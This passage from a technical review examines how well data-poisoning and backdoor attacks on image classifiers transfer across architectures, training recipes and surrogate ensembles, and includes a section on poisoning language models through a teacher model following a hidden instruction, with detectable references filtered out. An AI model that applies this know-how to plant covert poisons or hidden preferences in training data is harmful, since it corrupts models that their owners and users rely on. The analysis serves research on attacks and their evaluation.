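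The ResNet20 poisons lost very little in transfer. They succeeded more than 70% of the time on other architectures, compared with 72% on ResNet20 victims for the same pair of classes and the same 1% budget. MetaPoison gave the attacker an advantage by crafting the poisons on 24 copies of the surrogate, each at a different stage of training, and by recolouring the images slightly as well as changing pixel values by up to 8. The near-zero gap therefore cannot be compared directly with the gaps for a single ResNet-18.

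Huang and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry may come from batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network using their average and spread over the current batch of images. Their ResNet20 has it and their VGG13 does not. They propose that it regularises crafting, meaning that it discourages poisons from depending on the peculiarities of one network.

The later results do not fit this explanation well. ResNet-18 also has batch normalisation, so its poisons should transfer well, but they did poorly on VGG11 in both gradient-matching studies. Souri and colleagues do not say whether their VGG11 has batch normalisation. If it does, batch normalisation cannot explain the difference between the two directions, and if it doesn't, the ResNet-18 poisons should have transferred better than the VGG11 ones, which is the opposite of what they observed. ResNets and VGG networks also differ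 in shortcut connections, depth and number of weights. A proper test would be to make poisons on two versions of one architecture, with and without batch normalisation, and try both sets on the same victims.

In the first-order formula of Demontis and colleagues, the cosine between two networks' gradients for any image is the same in both directions. An asymmetry in transfer must therefore come from differences in the victims' sensitivity, or from the search ending at different poisons on different surrogates. Sensitivity probably accounts for some of the asymmetry in the backdoor results, because ResNet-18 is the easier victim. But the VGG11 poisons still retain 67% of the success rate that a surrogate of the victim's own type achieves, while the ResNet-18 poisons retain only 43%.

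A tester who knows how well poisons transfer from network A to network B cannot assume they transfer equally well from B to A. Huang and colleagues advise attackers to craft poisons on the strongest architecture available, which they considered to be ResNet20 in their experiments. In the backdoor experiments, that rule would have favoured ResNet-18, whose poisons transferred worse.

### Training settings and learning methods

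Huang and colleagues also tested training settings with the architecture held fixed. They made poisons on a six-layer convolutional network trained with a learning rate of 0.1, batches of 125 images and no regularisation. For each of ten target birds, they trained 30 victims with a poison budget of 1%. Some victims used other learning rates or batch sizes, and others added regularisation or augmentation. Large changes in the learning rate or batch size weakened the attack somewhat, but not severely, and augmentation weakened it no more than that. Gradient matching was far more fragile when the attacker did not simulate the augmentation.

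The length of training seems to matter little for the hidden-trigger backdoor. Souri and colleagues train their surrogates for 40 epochs and their victims for 80, and still get an 85% success rate on ResNet-18.

Older attacks depended more on the training recipe. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the convex polytope attack's success rate fell from 88% to 37% when they added augmentation and standardised the pixel values, and to 12% when they also replaced the Adam optimiser with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the more common choice for image networks. With the same augmentation and standardisation, feature collision fell from 92% to 42% with Adam and to 51% with SGD. These drops measure how much the attacks depend on a favourable recipe. They are not strictly a transfer gap, because the surrogate's training changed along with the victim's.

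Changing the victim's learning method can affect the transfer gap much more than changing its learning rate. In most poisoning research, the victim network learns from labelled images, but its owner can also use contrastive learning. This method trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered versions of one image, and usually different outputs for different images. The network does not use labels during this stage.

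Liu, Backes and Zhang (2023), in *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks*, tested such a change with poisons that lower a model's overall accuracy. The attacker alters every image in the CIFAR-10 training set by at most 8, which is a far larger budget than in the targeted attacks. Victims were ResNet-18 networks throughout. One kind of poison, called error-minimising, makes the training images so easy to classify that the network learns a shortcut and little else:

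| Victim's learning method | Accuracy on clean data | Error-minimising poisons | Contrastive poisons made with SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised learning | 94.59% | 18.47% | 93.80% |
| SimCLR (contrastive) | 91.18% | 88.81% | 38.70% |
| BYOL (contrastive) | 92.00% | 89.31% | 87.34% |
| MoCo (contrastive) | 91.43% | 89.34% | 78.68% |

The error-minimising poisons lowered a supervised victim's accuracy by 76 points and a SimCLR victim's by only about 2. Poisons made for SimCLR harmed the SimCLR victim but had little effect on the supervised one, or on BYOL, even though BYOL is also a contrastive method. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to different mechanisms. Supervised poisons add patterns that a linear rule can separate by class. Contrastive poisons interfere with the matching of two versions of one image, and their patterns are much less separable.

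Some poisons partly transfer between supervised and contrastive training. Another supervised attack reduced a supervised victim's accuracy to 6.94% and the contrastive victims' accuracy to between 75% and 77%. When Liu and colleagues alternated between supervised and contrastive training during crafting, the most accurate victim reached only 41.72%. Targeted poisons may not have a similar gap, because they affect one image and alter far fewer examples.

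### Missing and unfamiliar data

An attacker who publishes poisoned images cannot be sure that the victim model's owner will collect all of them, and may not have the owner's other training images. Geiping and colleagues tested both problems on ImageNet. In one test, they trained the surrogate on the full dataset and the victim on a random subset, which left out the same proportion of poisons and clean images. In the other, they trained the surrogate on a random subset and the victim on a newly drawn one.

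| Who lacks data | 50% removed | 70% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Victim only | 100% | 60% |
| Surrogate and victim | 80% | 60% |

The attack still worked with part of the surrogate's training data removed, but each cell in the table covers only five runs. A 60% success rate means three successes out of five, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to 95%. The test supports the claim that the attacker does not need the full dataset, but it cannot show whether removing 70% of the data hurts the attack more than removing 50%, or whether removing data makes any difference.

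In a larger experiment on CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues tested whether poisons depend on each other. They altered 5,000 dog images together, kept a random 500, and compared these with 500 dog images altered as a complete set. In each case they made the poisons six times and trained 300 victims on each set. The random subset worked slightly better. The poisons therefore do not need the rest of their set, so an attacker who loses some has fewer poisons, but the remaining ones are no less effective.

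This result also affects how to read the other MetaPoison figures, because Huang and colleagues drew their smaller sets of poisons from sets of 5,000. CIFAR-10 has exactly 5,000 training images per class, so the 500 poisons in a nominal 1% budget came from an attack computed on every dog image in the training set. An attacker who could alter only 500 images from the start might do a little worse.

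The size of the victim's dataset also matters, even when the share of poisons stays at 1%. Schwarzschild and colleagues increased the number of poisons from 5 to 500 and the training set from 500 images to 50,000. Feature collision's success rate rose from 46% to 78%, while convex polytope's fell from 100% to 26%. A rate measured on a small dataset may therefore be too high or too low for a large one, depending on the attack.

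### Victims that the attacker knows nothing about

In the experiments so far, the researchers chose the victim's architecture and training settings. Google's Cloud AutoML, which trained classifiers on images that customers uploaded, was a harder test because it hid these choices from customers. Two groups with several members in common attacked it in 2020.

Huang and colleagues uploaded CIFAR-10, with dog poisons made on ResNet20, to a system whose model was hidden. They trained 20 models there, two for each of ten target birds. The poisons succeeded more than 15% of the time with budgets as low as 0.5%. At that rate, the standard error is about 8 points if the 20 models are treated as independent, though the two for each bird are not. On ResNet20 victims, the poisons succeeded 72% of the time with a budget of 1%. Because the budgets differ, subtracting one rate from the other does not properly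 measure the transfer gap, but the attack clearly did much worse against the hidden system.

Geiping and colleagues uploaded a poisoned version of ImageNet, slightly reduced to fit the service's limit of a million images. They had made the poisons on a ResNet-18, with a budget of 0.1% and a bound of 32. They write that the attack on the hidden system required this bound, which was larger than in their other ImageNet tests. They trained five models and used a single target, an image of an otter that the poisons were meant to make the model label as a Labrador retriever.

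"Labrador retriever" was among the top five predictions of all five models but the top prediction of only one. A targeted attack counts as successful only if the target label is the top prediction, so the success rate is one in five, with a 95% confidence interval from below 1% to about 72%. The top-five result is hard to interpret because the paper does not report where an unpoisoned model would rank the label. By contrast, the same method succeeded 80% of the time against a ResNet-18 victim, with half the budget and a quarter of the perturbation.

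The two tests show that poisons can work on a commercial system whose design the attacker does not know. They cannot give a reliable success rate for such systems, and they provide little evidence about current ones. All the known architectures in the image experiments are convolutional networks, so the results also do not show how well the poisons would transfer to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

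### Language models as a contrasting case

A recent attack on language models appears to transfer much more readily. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that it works whichever model produces the poisoned text and whichever model trains on it. The attacker generates the poisons with a "teacher" model rather than optimising them against a surrogate's gradients. The teacher answers ordinary questions while following a hidden instruction to love a particular person, country or religion and to keep its answers short. The researchers remove every answer in which they can detect a reference to that subject, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest.

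The measure of success is how often the student names the subject when asked 50 variations of a question such as "Name your favourite...". The teachers were Google's Gemma-3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and the four students came from three developers. The attack worked for nearly every combination of teacher, student and subject. One exception was the pro-Stalin dataset written by GPT-4.1, perhaps because the model refused to adopt that attitude. Students trained on clean answers almost never named the subject.

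However, working on most models is not the same as working equally well on all of them. Draganov and colleagues trained three more students on 20,000 answers from Gemma-3:

| Student | Names Ronald Reagan | Names Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% |

Poisoning does not consistently work better on students more closely related to the teacher. Gemma-4 is a newer model in the teacher's series, but it adopted the preference for Reagan far less often than models from other developers. The ranking of the students also changes with the subject, so a transfer gap measured for one subject would be a poor estimate of the gap for another. Calculating the gap strictly would require a student identical to the teacher, and the table does not include one.

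The attacker in these tests also controls much more of the training data. Unless stated otherwise, every training example comes from the poisoned teacher, whereas most of the image experiments poison 1% or less of the training set. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean answers, the strength of the attack depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number. The type of question also mattered. With 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended questions, the student named Catholicism more than half the time, but with answers to moderately open-ended questions, it did so less than 20% of the time.

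The new results show that this version of the attack can work even when the teacher and student do not start from the same weights. Researchers had supposed that shared starting weights were necessary because an earlier method, subliminal learning, had almost no effect between different model families. Draganov and colleagues suggest that language models learn many of the same associations from their pretraining text, so subtle word choices point different models towards the same subject. They have not yet identified which features of the text carry the preference.

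## Using several surrogates at once

In an ensemble attack, the attacker uses S surrogates instead of one and looks for the alterations that do best on average over all of them. With gradient matching, the objective becomes

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathcal{B}(\Delta,\theta_s)$$

where 𝓑 is the gradient-matching loss defined above and θ_s stands for the weights of surrogate s. The alterations Δ are the same in every term. Two architectures can have different numbers of weights, so the attacker cannot simply add their gradients together. Instead, the attacker computes one cosine for each network and averages the resulting losses.

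Suppose one set of poisons has a loss of 0.2 on surrogate A and 1.1 on surrogate B, and another set has a loss of 0.5 on both. An attacker with only A chooses the first set, although a loss above 1 means that the poisons push B slightly away from the attacker's goal. An attacker with both surrogates compares the average losses, 0.65 and 0.5, and chooses the second set.

This average estimates the expectation over possible victims. For poisons fixed in advance, its error would shrink with the square root of S, so four surrogates would give half the error of one. But the attacker adjusts the poisons to suit these particular networks, so they do better on the surrogates than on new networks, much as a classifier does better on its training images than on new ones. Adding surrogates reduces this overfitting, but only for the properties in which the surrogates differ.

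Papers use "ensemble" for two different remedies. A same-architecture ensemble consists of copies of one design, trained from different starting weights and with the data in different orders, and addresses the attacker's uncertainty about the random seed. A mixed ensemble contains several designs and addresses uncertainty about the architecture. It does so less reliably, because the attacker picks a few designs by hand and the victim network may be unlike any of them.

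### From altered test images to poisons

The technique comes from evasion attacks. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found that altered images easily caused errors on other networks, but almost never made those networks give a label of the attacker's choice. When they computed the alterations on several networks together, a large proportion of the images did produce the chosen label on other networks. The method also worked against Clarifai.com, a commercial image classifier. In their objective, as the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) presents it, each network has its own weight and the weights add up to 1. The poisoning attacks described here weight all networks equally.

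Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to poisons in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*. They expected poisons to transfer less easily than evasion attacks, because an evasion attacker faces an unknown but fixed decision boundary, while a poisoner's victim has yet to learn its boundary and will learn it partly from the poisons. Some evasion attackers can also query the victim and train a surrogate to imitate it, which a poisoner cannot do before the victim exists.

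The victims mostly used frozen feature extractors, so the attack started from feature collision and summed its loss over all the surrogates. The results were disappointing because each poison had to match hundreds or thousands of the target's features in every network at once, and the optimiser often achieved this by making parts of the target visible in the poison image. In one case, the tail of the target fish appeared in a picture of a hook.

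Convex polytope, the attack that Zhu and colleagues proposed instead, asks less of each poison. The attacker makes k poisons p₁, …, p_k for a target t and minimises

$$\frac{1}{2S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{\big\|\phi_s(t)-\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_{s,j}\,\phi_s(p_j)\big\|^{2}}{\|\phi_s(t)\|^{2}}$$

Here φ_s(x) is the list of features that surrogate s computes for image x. The coefficients c_{s,j} are nonnegative and add up to 1 for each surrogate, so the inner sum is a weighted average of the poisons' features. If the target's features equal this average, any linear classifier that labels all the poisons "ship" also labels the target "ship", because the target's score is the same weighted average of the poisons' scores. No single poison has to resemble the target. Each surrogate has its own coefficients, so the target's features can be a different weighted average in each network. The denominator stops a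 network with large feature values from dominating the sum. Gradient matching doesn't need this correction, since a cosine has the same range on every network.

Zhu and colleagues used 18 surrogates from six architectures, each trained at three rates of dropout, a technique that switches off neurons at random. They altered five ship images in a fine-tuning set of 500, with a bound of about 25, to try to get each of 50 frog photographs classified as a ship. They tested the poisons on eight victims. Six had the same architectures as the surrogates but new random seeds, and two, ResNet-18 and DenseNet121, had architectures missing from the ensemble. With the same 18 surrogates, feature collision succeeded no more than half the time on any victim, while convex polytope came close to half or exceeded it on most of them.

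Zhu and colleagues write that the attacker would ideally use arbitrarily many networks from the victim's class, but memory limits the number. As a substitute that needs little extra memory, they left dropout on while making the poisons, so that each surrogate became a slightly different network at every step. These variants share most of their weights, so they vary less than separately trained networks.

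Convex polytope's objective does not push the target further in once it has crossed the edge of the region between the poisons, and a target near the edge can easily fall outside on an unfamiliar network. The later *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) fixed every coefficient at 1/k, which pulls the target towards the centre. With the same 18 surrogates and frozen extractors, a version that averaged three dropout draws per step beat convex polytope by 7.44 percentage points on average. When the victims fine-tuned all their layers, the margin was 26.75 points.

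Neither paper repeats its main experiment with one surrogate to show how much of this success comes from having 18, but Aghakhani and colleagues added more victims to the single-surrogate benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues. There, bullseye polytope succeeded 85% of the time on the attacker's own ResNet-18, 10% on a ResNet-18 with other weights, and 6% to 9% on four other architectures, so almost all of the loss came from the new weights. With 18 surrogates and a similar bound, the attack averaged 33% over the eight victims. The two experiments also differ in their training data and choice of targets, so the ensemble may not account for the whole difference.

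An ensemble helps little when all its surrogates differ from the victim in the same way. In their main experiments, Aghakhani and colleagues trained the surrogates on the same data as the victim's feature extractor. When they instead trained surrogates and victims on separate images, both polytope attacks succeeded only 20% to 25% of the time. With shared data, the attacks had reached 37% and 43% with a fifth as many optimisation steps. The victims with separate data were also trained on half as many images, which may explain part of the drop.

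When victims fine-tuned all their layers, the attackers used 12 surrogates of four architectures, and both papers report that the poisons transferred very poorly to GoogLeNet. Both attribute this to GoogLeNet's unusual design, which is plausible, but neither includes poisons made on GoogLeNet itself for this setting. It may simply be hard to poison, even with surrogates of its own architecture.

### Copies of one architecture

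The polytope attacks rely on features that stay more or less in place. For victims trained from scratch, the evidence comes from gradient matching. Souri and colleagues made hidden-trigger backdoors on one, two and four copies of ResNet-18 and tested them on new ResNet-18 victims:

| Surrogates (S) | Success rate (standard error) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63.49% (6.13) |
| 2 | 64.70% (5.65) |
| 4 | 74.81% (4.10) |

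These runs did not retrain the surrogates during crafting; retraining raises the rates further. Adding a second copy made almost no difference. Going from one copy to four added 11 points, about 1.5 times the standard error of the difference if the runs are independent.

Geiping and colleagues found a gain of similar size for targeted poisons. On the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, they compared the single ResNet-18 surrogate with two ensembles:

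| Surrogates | ResNet-18 victims | MobileNet-V2 victims | VGG11 victims | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% | 29.67% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% | 33.00% |
| Two each of ResNet-18, MobileNet-V2 and VGG11 | 49% | 38% | 35% | 40.67% |

Using four ResNet-18s instead of one raised the success rate on ResNet-18 victims by 10 points, which is also about 1.4 standard errors. If the two experiments measure the same effect, the combined estimate is a gain of 10.6 points with a standard error of 5.1, so adding copies of the victim's architecture probably helps. Geiping and colleagues describe the improvement from ensembles as modest but stable. They also found that larger ensembles benefit from more restarts, perhaps because poisons that suit many networks are harder to find.

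On the other architectures, the three extra ResNet-18s made no measurable difference. The rate went from 36% to 37% for MobileNet-V2 and from 8% to 7% for VGG11. Adding copies of an architecture the victim doesn't use only improves the estimate of the average for that architecture.

### When the victim's type is in the ensemble

The mixed ensemble in the last row raised the success rate on VGG11 from 7% to 35%, a difference of about five standard errors. Geiping and colleagues present the ensemble as a simple workaround for the poor transfer to VGG11, since one poisoned dataset can compromise all three architectures.

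But two of the six surrogates were also VGG11s. The victims had new random seeds, so they were not copies of any surrogate, but the attacker had crafted the poisons using the same architecture. The experiment therefore shows that one set of poisons can work against several architectures the attacker has anticipated, not what happens when the owner picks one the attacker left out. A reader who takes the 35% as a black-box result will overestimate how well mixed ensembles transfer.

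The result is useful for a different threat, an attacker who doesn't know which architecture the owner will use. Only a few architectures are popular, so including all the likely ones among the surrogates may be enough. Covering three architectures also lowered the success rate only slightly in this test. The poisons succeeded against ResNet-18 victims 49% of the time when two of the six surrogates were ResNet-18s, compared with 55% when all four surrogates were ResNet-18s, a difference well within the noise.

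Two more runs would have made the VGG11 result easier to interpret. One would craft poisons only on VGG11s, to measure how high the rate can go when the attacker knows the architecture. The other would craft them on ResNet-18s and MobileNet-V2s together, to test whether a mixture without VGG11s helps against a VGG11 victim.

### Leaving the victim's type out

Souri and colleagues ran the second kind of test for their backdoor. For each of the same three architectures, they made poisons on four surrogates of the other two architectures and tested them on victims of that architecture. They also made poisons on six surrogates that included all three architectures. They did not retrain the surrogates in either ensemble during crafting. The table also includes their earlier result for a single ResNet-18, which they retrained four times.

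| Victim | One ResNet-18, retrained | Four surrogates, victim's type left out | Six surrogates, victim's type included | Gain from inclusion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | – | 63.11% | 68.46% | 5.4 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 29.10% | 42.40% | 67.28% | 24.9 |
| VGG11 | 31.96% | 55.28% | 85.37% | 30.1 |
| Mean | 30.53% | 53.60% | 73.70% | 20.1 |

The means here are calculated from the individual rates. The paper's printed means for the first column (29.86%) and the six-surrogate ensemble (73.30%) don't match those rates, but the differences are too small to matter.

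Mixed ensembles help against architectures they do not contain. Compared with the single ResNet-18, the mixed ensemble raised the success rate by 13 points on MobileNet-V2 and by 23 points on VGG11. The single ResNet-18 had scored about 43 points below a matching surrogate on each of these victims, so the ensemble recovered about 30% of the loss on MobileNet-V2 and about 54% on VGG11. The VGG11 figure drops to 43% if we use the higher of the paper's two results for matching surrogates.

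These shares are rough because the single surrogate was retrained and the ensembles were not. If retraining helps as much on unfamiliar architectures as on familiar ones, the ensembles would have recovered more with it. The ensembles also contained four networks rather than one. Geiping and colleagues' four ResNet-18s did not help against VGG11, which suggests that the variety of architectures mattered more than the number of networks, but their experiment used a different attack.

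ResNet-18 victims allow a fairer comparison, because both sets of poisons were made with four surrogates and no retraining. Poisons made on four ResNet-18s succeeded 74.81% of the time, and poisons made on two MobileNet-V2s and two VGG11s succeeded 63.11% of the time. Not having the victim's architecture lowered the success rate by about 12 points. The four mismatched surrogates did about as well as a single ResNet-18 surrogate, whose poisons succeeded 63.49% of the time.

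The average gain of 20 points from including the victim's type overstates the value of knowing the architecture, because the larger ensemble also has two more networks. A cleaner test would compare that ensemble with six surrogates of the other two types. But ensemble size alone is unlikely to explain gains of 25 and 30 points, since going from one ResNet-18 to four added only 11.

An architecture left out of the ensemble can also be closely related to one that is in it. In another run, Souri and colleagues used two MobileNet-V2s and two ResNet-34s, which are deeper relatives of ResNet-18. These poisons reached 70.30% on ResNet-18, slightly more than the ensemble that contained ResNet-18. On VGG11, they reached 46.48%, compared with 55.28% when the two ResNets in the ensemble were ResNet-18s. Swapping one ResNet for another changed the VGG11 result by about 9 points, and the paper gives no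 standard errors for any of these transfers, so differences of that size deserve little weight.

Someone testing a defence should include the victim's architecture among the surrogates to simulate an attacker who guesses it correctly, and leave out that architecture and its close relatives to simulate one who doesn't know it. In these experiments, that choice changed the measured success of the same attack by up to 30 points, even with no defence in place.

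### Choosing the surrogates

None of the gradient-matching experiments compares different ways of choosing the members of an ensemble. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025), a more recent paper, compares choices of a single surrogate, which it uses to decide which training texts to poison. The transformer language models BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT worked well as surrogates for one another. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word, generally did worse against transformer victims, most clearly on film reviews. This suggests that a surrogate from the victim's architecture family can be enough. However, the surrogate here only ranks existing texts, and pixel changes computed from a network's gradients may depend much more on that network's details.

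Evasion research offers more guidance on choosing an ensemble. According to *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), researchers often pick surrogates by intuition or at random and get networks that are too alike. The paper instead measures the cosine similarity between networks' gradients on a sample of data, starts with the least similar pair, and keeps adding the network least similar to those already chosen. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) recommends covering different training methods before different architecture families. In its experiments, weaknesses differed more between ordinarily trained networks and networks trained to resist altered images than between architecture families. Poisoning may follow a similar pattern, since accuracy-degrading poisons made for supervised ResNet-18s did little to ResNet-18s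 trained by contrastive learning. Geiping and Souri's ensembles vary the architecture but not the learning method.

An attacker can also use a large pool of surrogates without running all of them at every step. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, took 20 networks already trained on ImageNet and drew four at random for each of ten optimisation steps. Such an attack uses about 18 of the 20 in total. With a standard momentum-based attack, the success rate averaged 88.4% over eight victims, compared with 72.6% when the same four networks were used throughout and 93.2% when all 20 were used at every step. All the surrogates were convolutional networks, yet the success rate on one vision transformer rose from 54.7% to 77.3%. In a smaller test, drawing three networks per step from a pool of four did as well as using all four every time.

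This may not carry over to poisons. The victims had finished training before the attack, so they never learned from the altered images. A poisoner can cover finished networks better and still not know how a new network will respond while it trains on the poisons. Any wrong label also counted as a success in the attack, whereas a targeted poison has to produce one particular label. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that specific labels transfer much less readily.

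Changing the networks at every step can also make the optimisation unstable. Aghakhani and colleagues saw this with dropout, which alters each surrogate at random. The bullseye polytope loss fluctuated so much that it had trouble converging, and averaging three dropout draws per step raised the success rate by 8.5 points for victims that fine-tuned all their layers. Gradient matching might become unstable in the same way if the attacker swapped whole networks. A direct test would be to make poisons with a fixed ensemble and with a rotating one, then train victims from scratch with an architecture that neither ensemble includes.

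## Surrogates at different stages of training

Nearly all the surrogates described so far had finished training before the attacker used them. A victim trained from scratch starts with random weights and learns from the poisons through thousands of partly trained states. In the toy network, changing a single weight reversed the effect of a poison. A real network's weights change far more between the first epoch and the last, so a poison fitted to a finished network may fail to help the attack, or even work against it, when the victim is early in training.

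While developing MetaPoison in 2020, Huang and colleagues found that poisons made on a single surrogate overfitted to that network's weights at a single epoch and failed to steer newly initialised networks. They therefore crafted each set of poisons on many networks at once, each at a different point in its training.

### The MetaPoison algorithm

The attacker starts with 24 surrogates of one architecture, each with its own random weights, and trains them on clean data. The first surrogate trains for one epoch, the second for two, and so on. The attacker also sets a last epoch T, which these settings imply is 24. Each round of crafting then has five steps:

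1. Copy every surrogate and train the copies for two updates on data that includes the current poisons. This is the look-ahead.
2. Measure the attacker's loss on each copy. This loss falls below zero when the network gives the target the attacker's label.
3. Average the 24 losses, work out how the average would change with each pixel of the poisons, adjust the poisons, and cut back any change that exceeds the bound.
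4. Discard the copies and train every surrogate for one more epoch on clean data.
5. Give new random weights to any surrogate that has passed epoch T, so that it starts again from epoch 0.

A standard run has 60 rounds. In each round, the attacker repeats the look-ahead on small batches until the batches have covered the whole dataset once.

For a surrogate with weights θ, the look-ahead computes

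$$\theta'=\theta-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\Delta;\theta),\qquad \theta''=\theta'-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\Delta;\theta')$$

where α is the learning rate and 𝓛_train is the ordinary training loss on clean and poisoned images together. With S surrogates, the attacker minimises

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta''_s(\Delta)\big)$$

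This objective is closely related to gradient matching. If the look-ahead is only one update, lowering the attacker's loss approximately amounts to raising the inner product between the poisons' gradient and the gradient of the attacker's loss. Gradient matching also divides this product by the lengths of the two gradients. Without that division, surrogates at stages with large gradients can dominate MetaPoison's average.

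### Three surrogates over four rounds

Suppose the attacker has three surrogates, A, B and C, and sets T to 6. The surrogates begin at epochs 2, 4 and 6:

| Round | A | B | C | After the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | C passes epoch 6 and gets new random weights |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 | No reset |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 1 | B passes epoch 6 and gets new random weights |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 2 | No reset |

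Suppose that in round 1, slightly brightening one pixel of a frog would change the attacker's loss by −0.3 on A, −0.1 on B and +0.1 on C. The average change is −0.1, so the attacker brightens the pixel. An attacker who had only C, the most fully trained network, would have darkened it and made the poison less effective on A and B.

After four rounds, the attacker has adjusted the poisons on networks from five random starts, which together covered every epoch from 0 to 6. With 24 surrogates, 60 rounds and T = 24, there are about 80 random starts.

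Every look-ahead starts from weights trained only on clean data, whereas a real victim trains on the poisons from its first epoch. Retraining the surrogates on the poisons addresses this mismatch. The surrogates also cover only about the first eighth of the victim's training, because they restart after epoch 24 and the victims in these experiments train for 200 epochs.

### What each part contributes

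Huang and colleagues varied the number of surrogates and found that poisons made on only one were ineffective. Success rose as they added surrogates and levelled off near 24. This test does not show how much of the gain comes from staggering, because a larger ensemble contains both more networks and more stages of training. Comparing 24 staggered surrogates with 24 at the same epoch would separate the two effects.

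The evidence for resets is weaker. Poisons succeeded 60% of the time when the surrogates got new starting weights during crafting, compared with 51% when they kept their original ones. Huang and colleagues call this improvement "modest but significant", based on 100 victims. Even if they trained 100 victims for each version, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 percentage points, so the 9-point gap could easily be due to chance. Resets make sense in principle because they increase the number of random starts from 24 to about 80, but this experiment does not establish that they help.

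Looking only one update ahead was not enough. Success rates were roughly the same for two to nine updates and slightly higher for twelve. Huang and colleagues chose two to save computation. They also argue that a short look-ahead keeps the poisons from fitting one training path too closely.

The short look-ahead also helps explain why the poisons kept improving up to round 200, long after the crafting loss had levelled off. The loss fell from about 9 to about 4 before levelling off, so two updates moved the target towards the attacker's label but not all the way. A victim makes many thousands of updates, and their small effects can add up. The main MetaPoison results come from only 60 rounds, so they may understate the attack.

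Huang and colleagues found that the pushes did add up. They tracked the attacker's loss for one photograph of a bird while training 72 victims at each of three poison budgets. The loss began at about the same level in all the victims. It rose to around 12 without poisons, stayed near zero with a budget of 0.5%, so that the attack sometimes worked, and fell to around −6 with a budget of 5%. Accuracy during training looked the same at all three budgets, so the victim's owner would not have noticed the difference.

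### Why one finished network can be enough

Later in 2020, Geiping and colleagues, including several of the MetaPoison researchers, got better results from a single fully trained network with fixed weights. With a poison budget of 1% and a perturbation bound of 16, their gradient matching method fooled 90% of ResNet-18 victims, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison, a difference of about five standard errors. On a six-layer network, the rates were 86.25% and 35%.

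The comparison is not entirely fair to MetaPoison. Geiping and colleagues ran its original code, which its designers had tuned for a bound of 8 combined with a slight recolouring of the images. MetaPoison seemed to overfit at a bound of 32, so on the six-layer network they ran it at 16 and gradient matching at 32. The victims also trained on randomly cropped and flipped images, which the MetaPoison algorithm does not simulate.

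Simulated augmentation cannot fully explain why one surrogate network is enough or why the attack survives the early epochs. Gradient matching on one surrogate also fooled every victim when neither the attacker nor the victims used augmentation.

The larger bound probably helps because it lets a poison get closer to being a copy of the target, and an exact copy would match the target's gradient at every stage of training. With a bound of 8, gradient matching did much worse on CIFAR-10 but still fooled 80% of ResNet-18 victims on ImageNet, so a large bound is not always necessary.

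That leaves the objective and how thoroughly the attacker optimises it. Ignoring the lengths of the gradients seems to help. Gradient matching did much worse with squared distance, and MetaPoison did poorly when it looked ahead only one update, the version most like gradient matching but without the division by length. Thorough optimisation also matters, since cutting gradient matching to 50 steps lowered its success rate to about MetaPoison's. If MetaPoison ran for its usual 60 rounds in the comparison, some of its deficit may come from stopping early.

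A finished network may also represent the part of training that matters most. Geiping and colleagues tracked gradient alignment in one clean and one poisoned network, and the sign of the alignment differed between them only after the first phase of training. If that is typical, the attacker loses little by ignoring the early epochs. MetaPoison's surrogates, which restart after epoch 24 of 200, may then concentrate on the wrong part of training.

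Geiping and colleagues also tested how long the surrogate needs to train before crafting begins. With a bound of 16, 20 epochs could be enough, half their usual training run. With a bound of 8, success kept increasing with more pretraining. (The paper's text gives 8 for both cases, but the easier one must be 16.) A well-trained surrogate is therefore useful when the attacker can make only small changes. This test varied how long a single network was trained, so it does not show whether adding less-trained networks to a fully trained one would help. Running gradient matching on a staggered ensemble and on a fully trained ensemble of the same size would settle the question.

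### Checkpoints from a single training run

MetaPoison trains a separate network for each stage. Training one network and saving its weights at intervals takes less compute, and the saved versions, or checkpoints, can serve as an ensemble. *Self-Ensemble Protection* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) uses this approach for a different kind of poison. It alters every image in the training set to lower the trained model's overall accuracy, so that a competitor who copies the data cannot train a good model on it. Because the method does not aim at a particular image, its results do not show how well checkpoints would work for targeted poisons.

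Checkpoints from the same training run can differ enough to make a useful ensemble. Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs and, for 1,000 images, computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at epochs 24, 48, 72, 96 and 120. The gradients from different checkpoints were nearly at right angles, about as different as those from five separate architectures. The network goes through thousands of updates between checkpoints, and although it still recognises the same objects, the small pixel changes that would make it misclassify them are different.

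This result is not very surprising, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values and two random directions in that many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. Still, to a first approximation, a change computed on one checkpoint will have little effect on another. If n gradients are perpendicular and equally long, their sum has a cosine of 1/√n with each of them. For 15 checkpoints this is 0.26, so a step along the sum makes some progress on all 15, whereas a step along one gradient makes progress on only one.

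The basic method adds up the gradients in this way. For an image x, the attacker picks a wrong class y′ and repeatedly changes the pixels to reduce

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x;\theta_k),\,y'\big)$$

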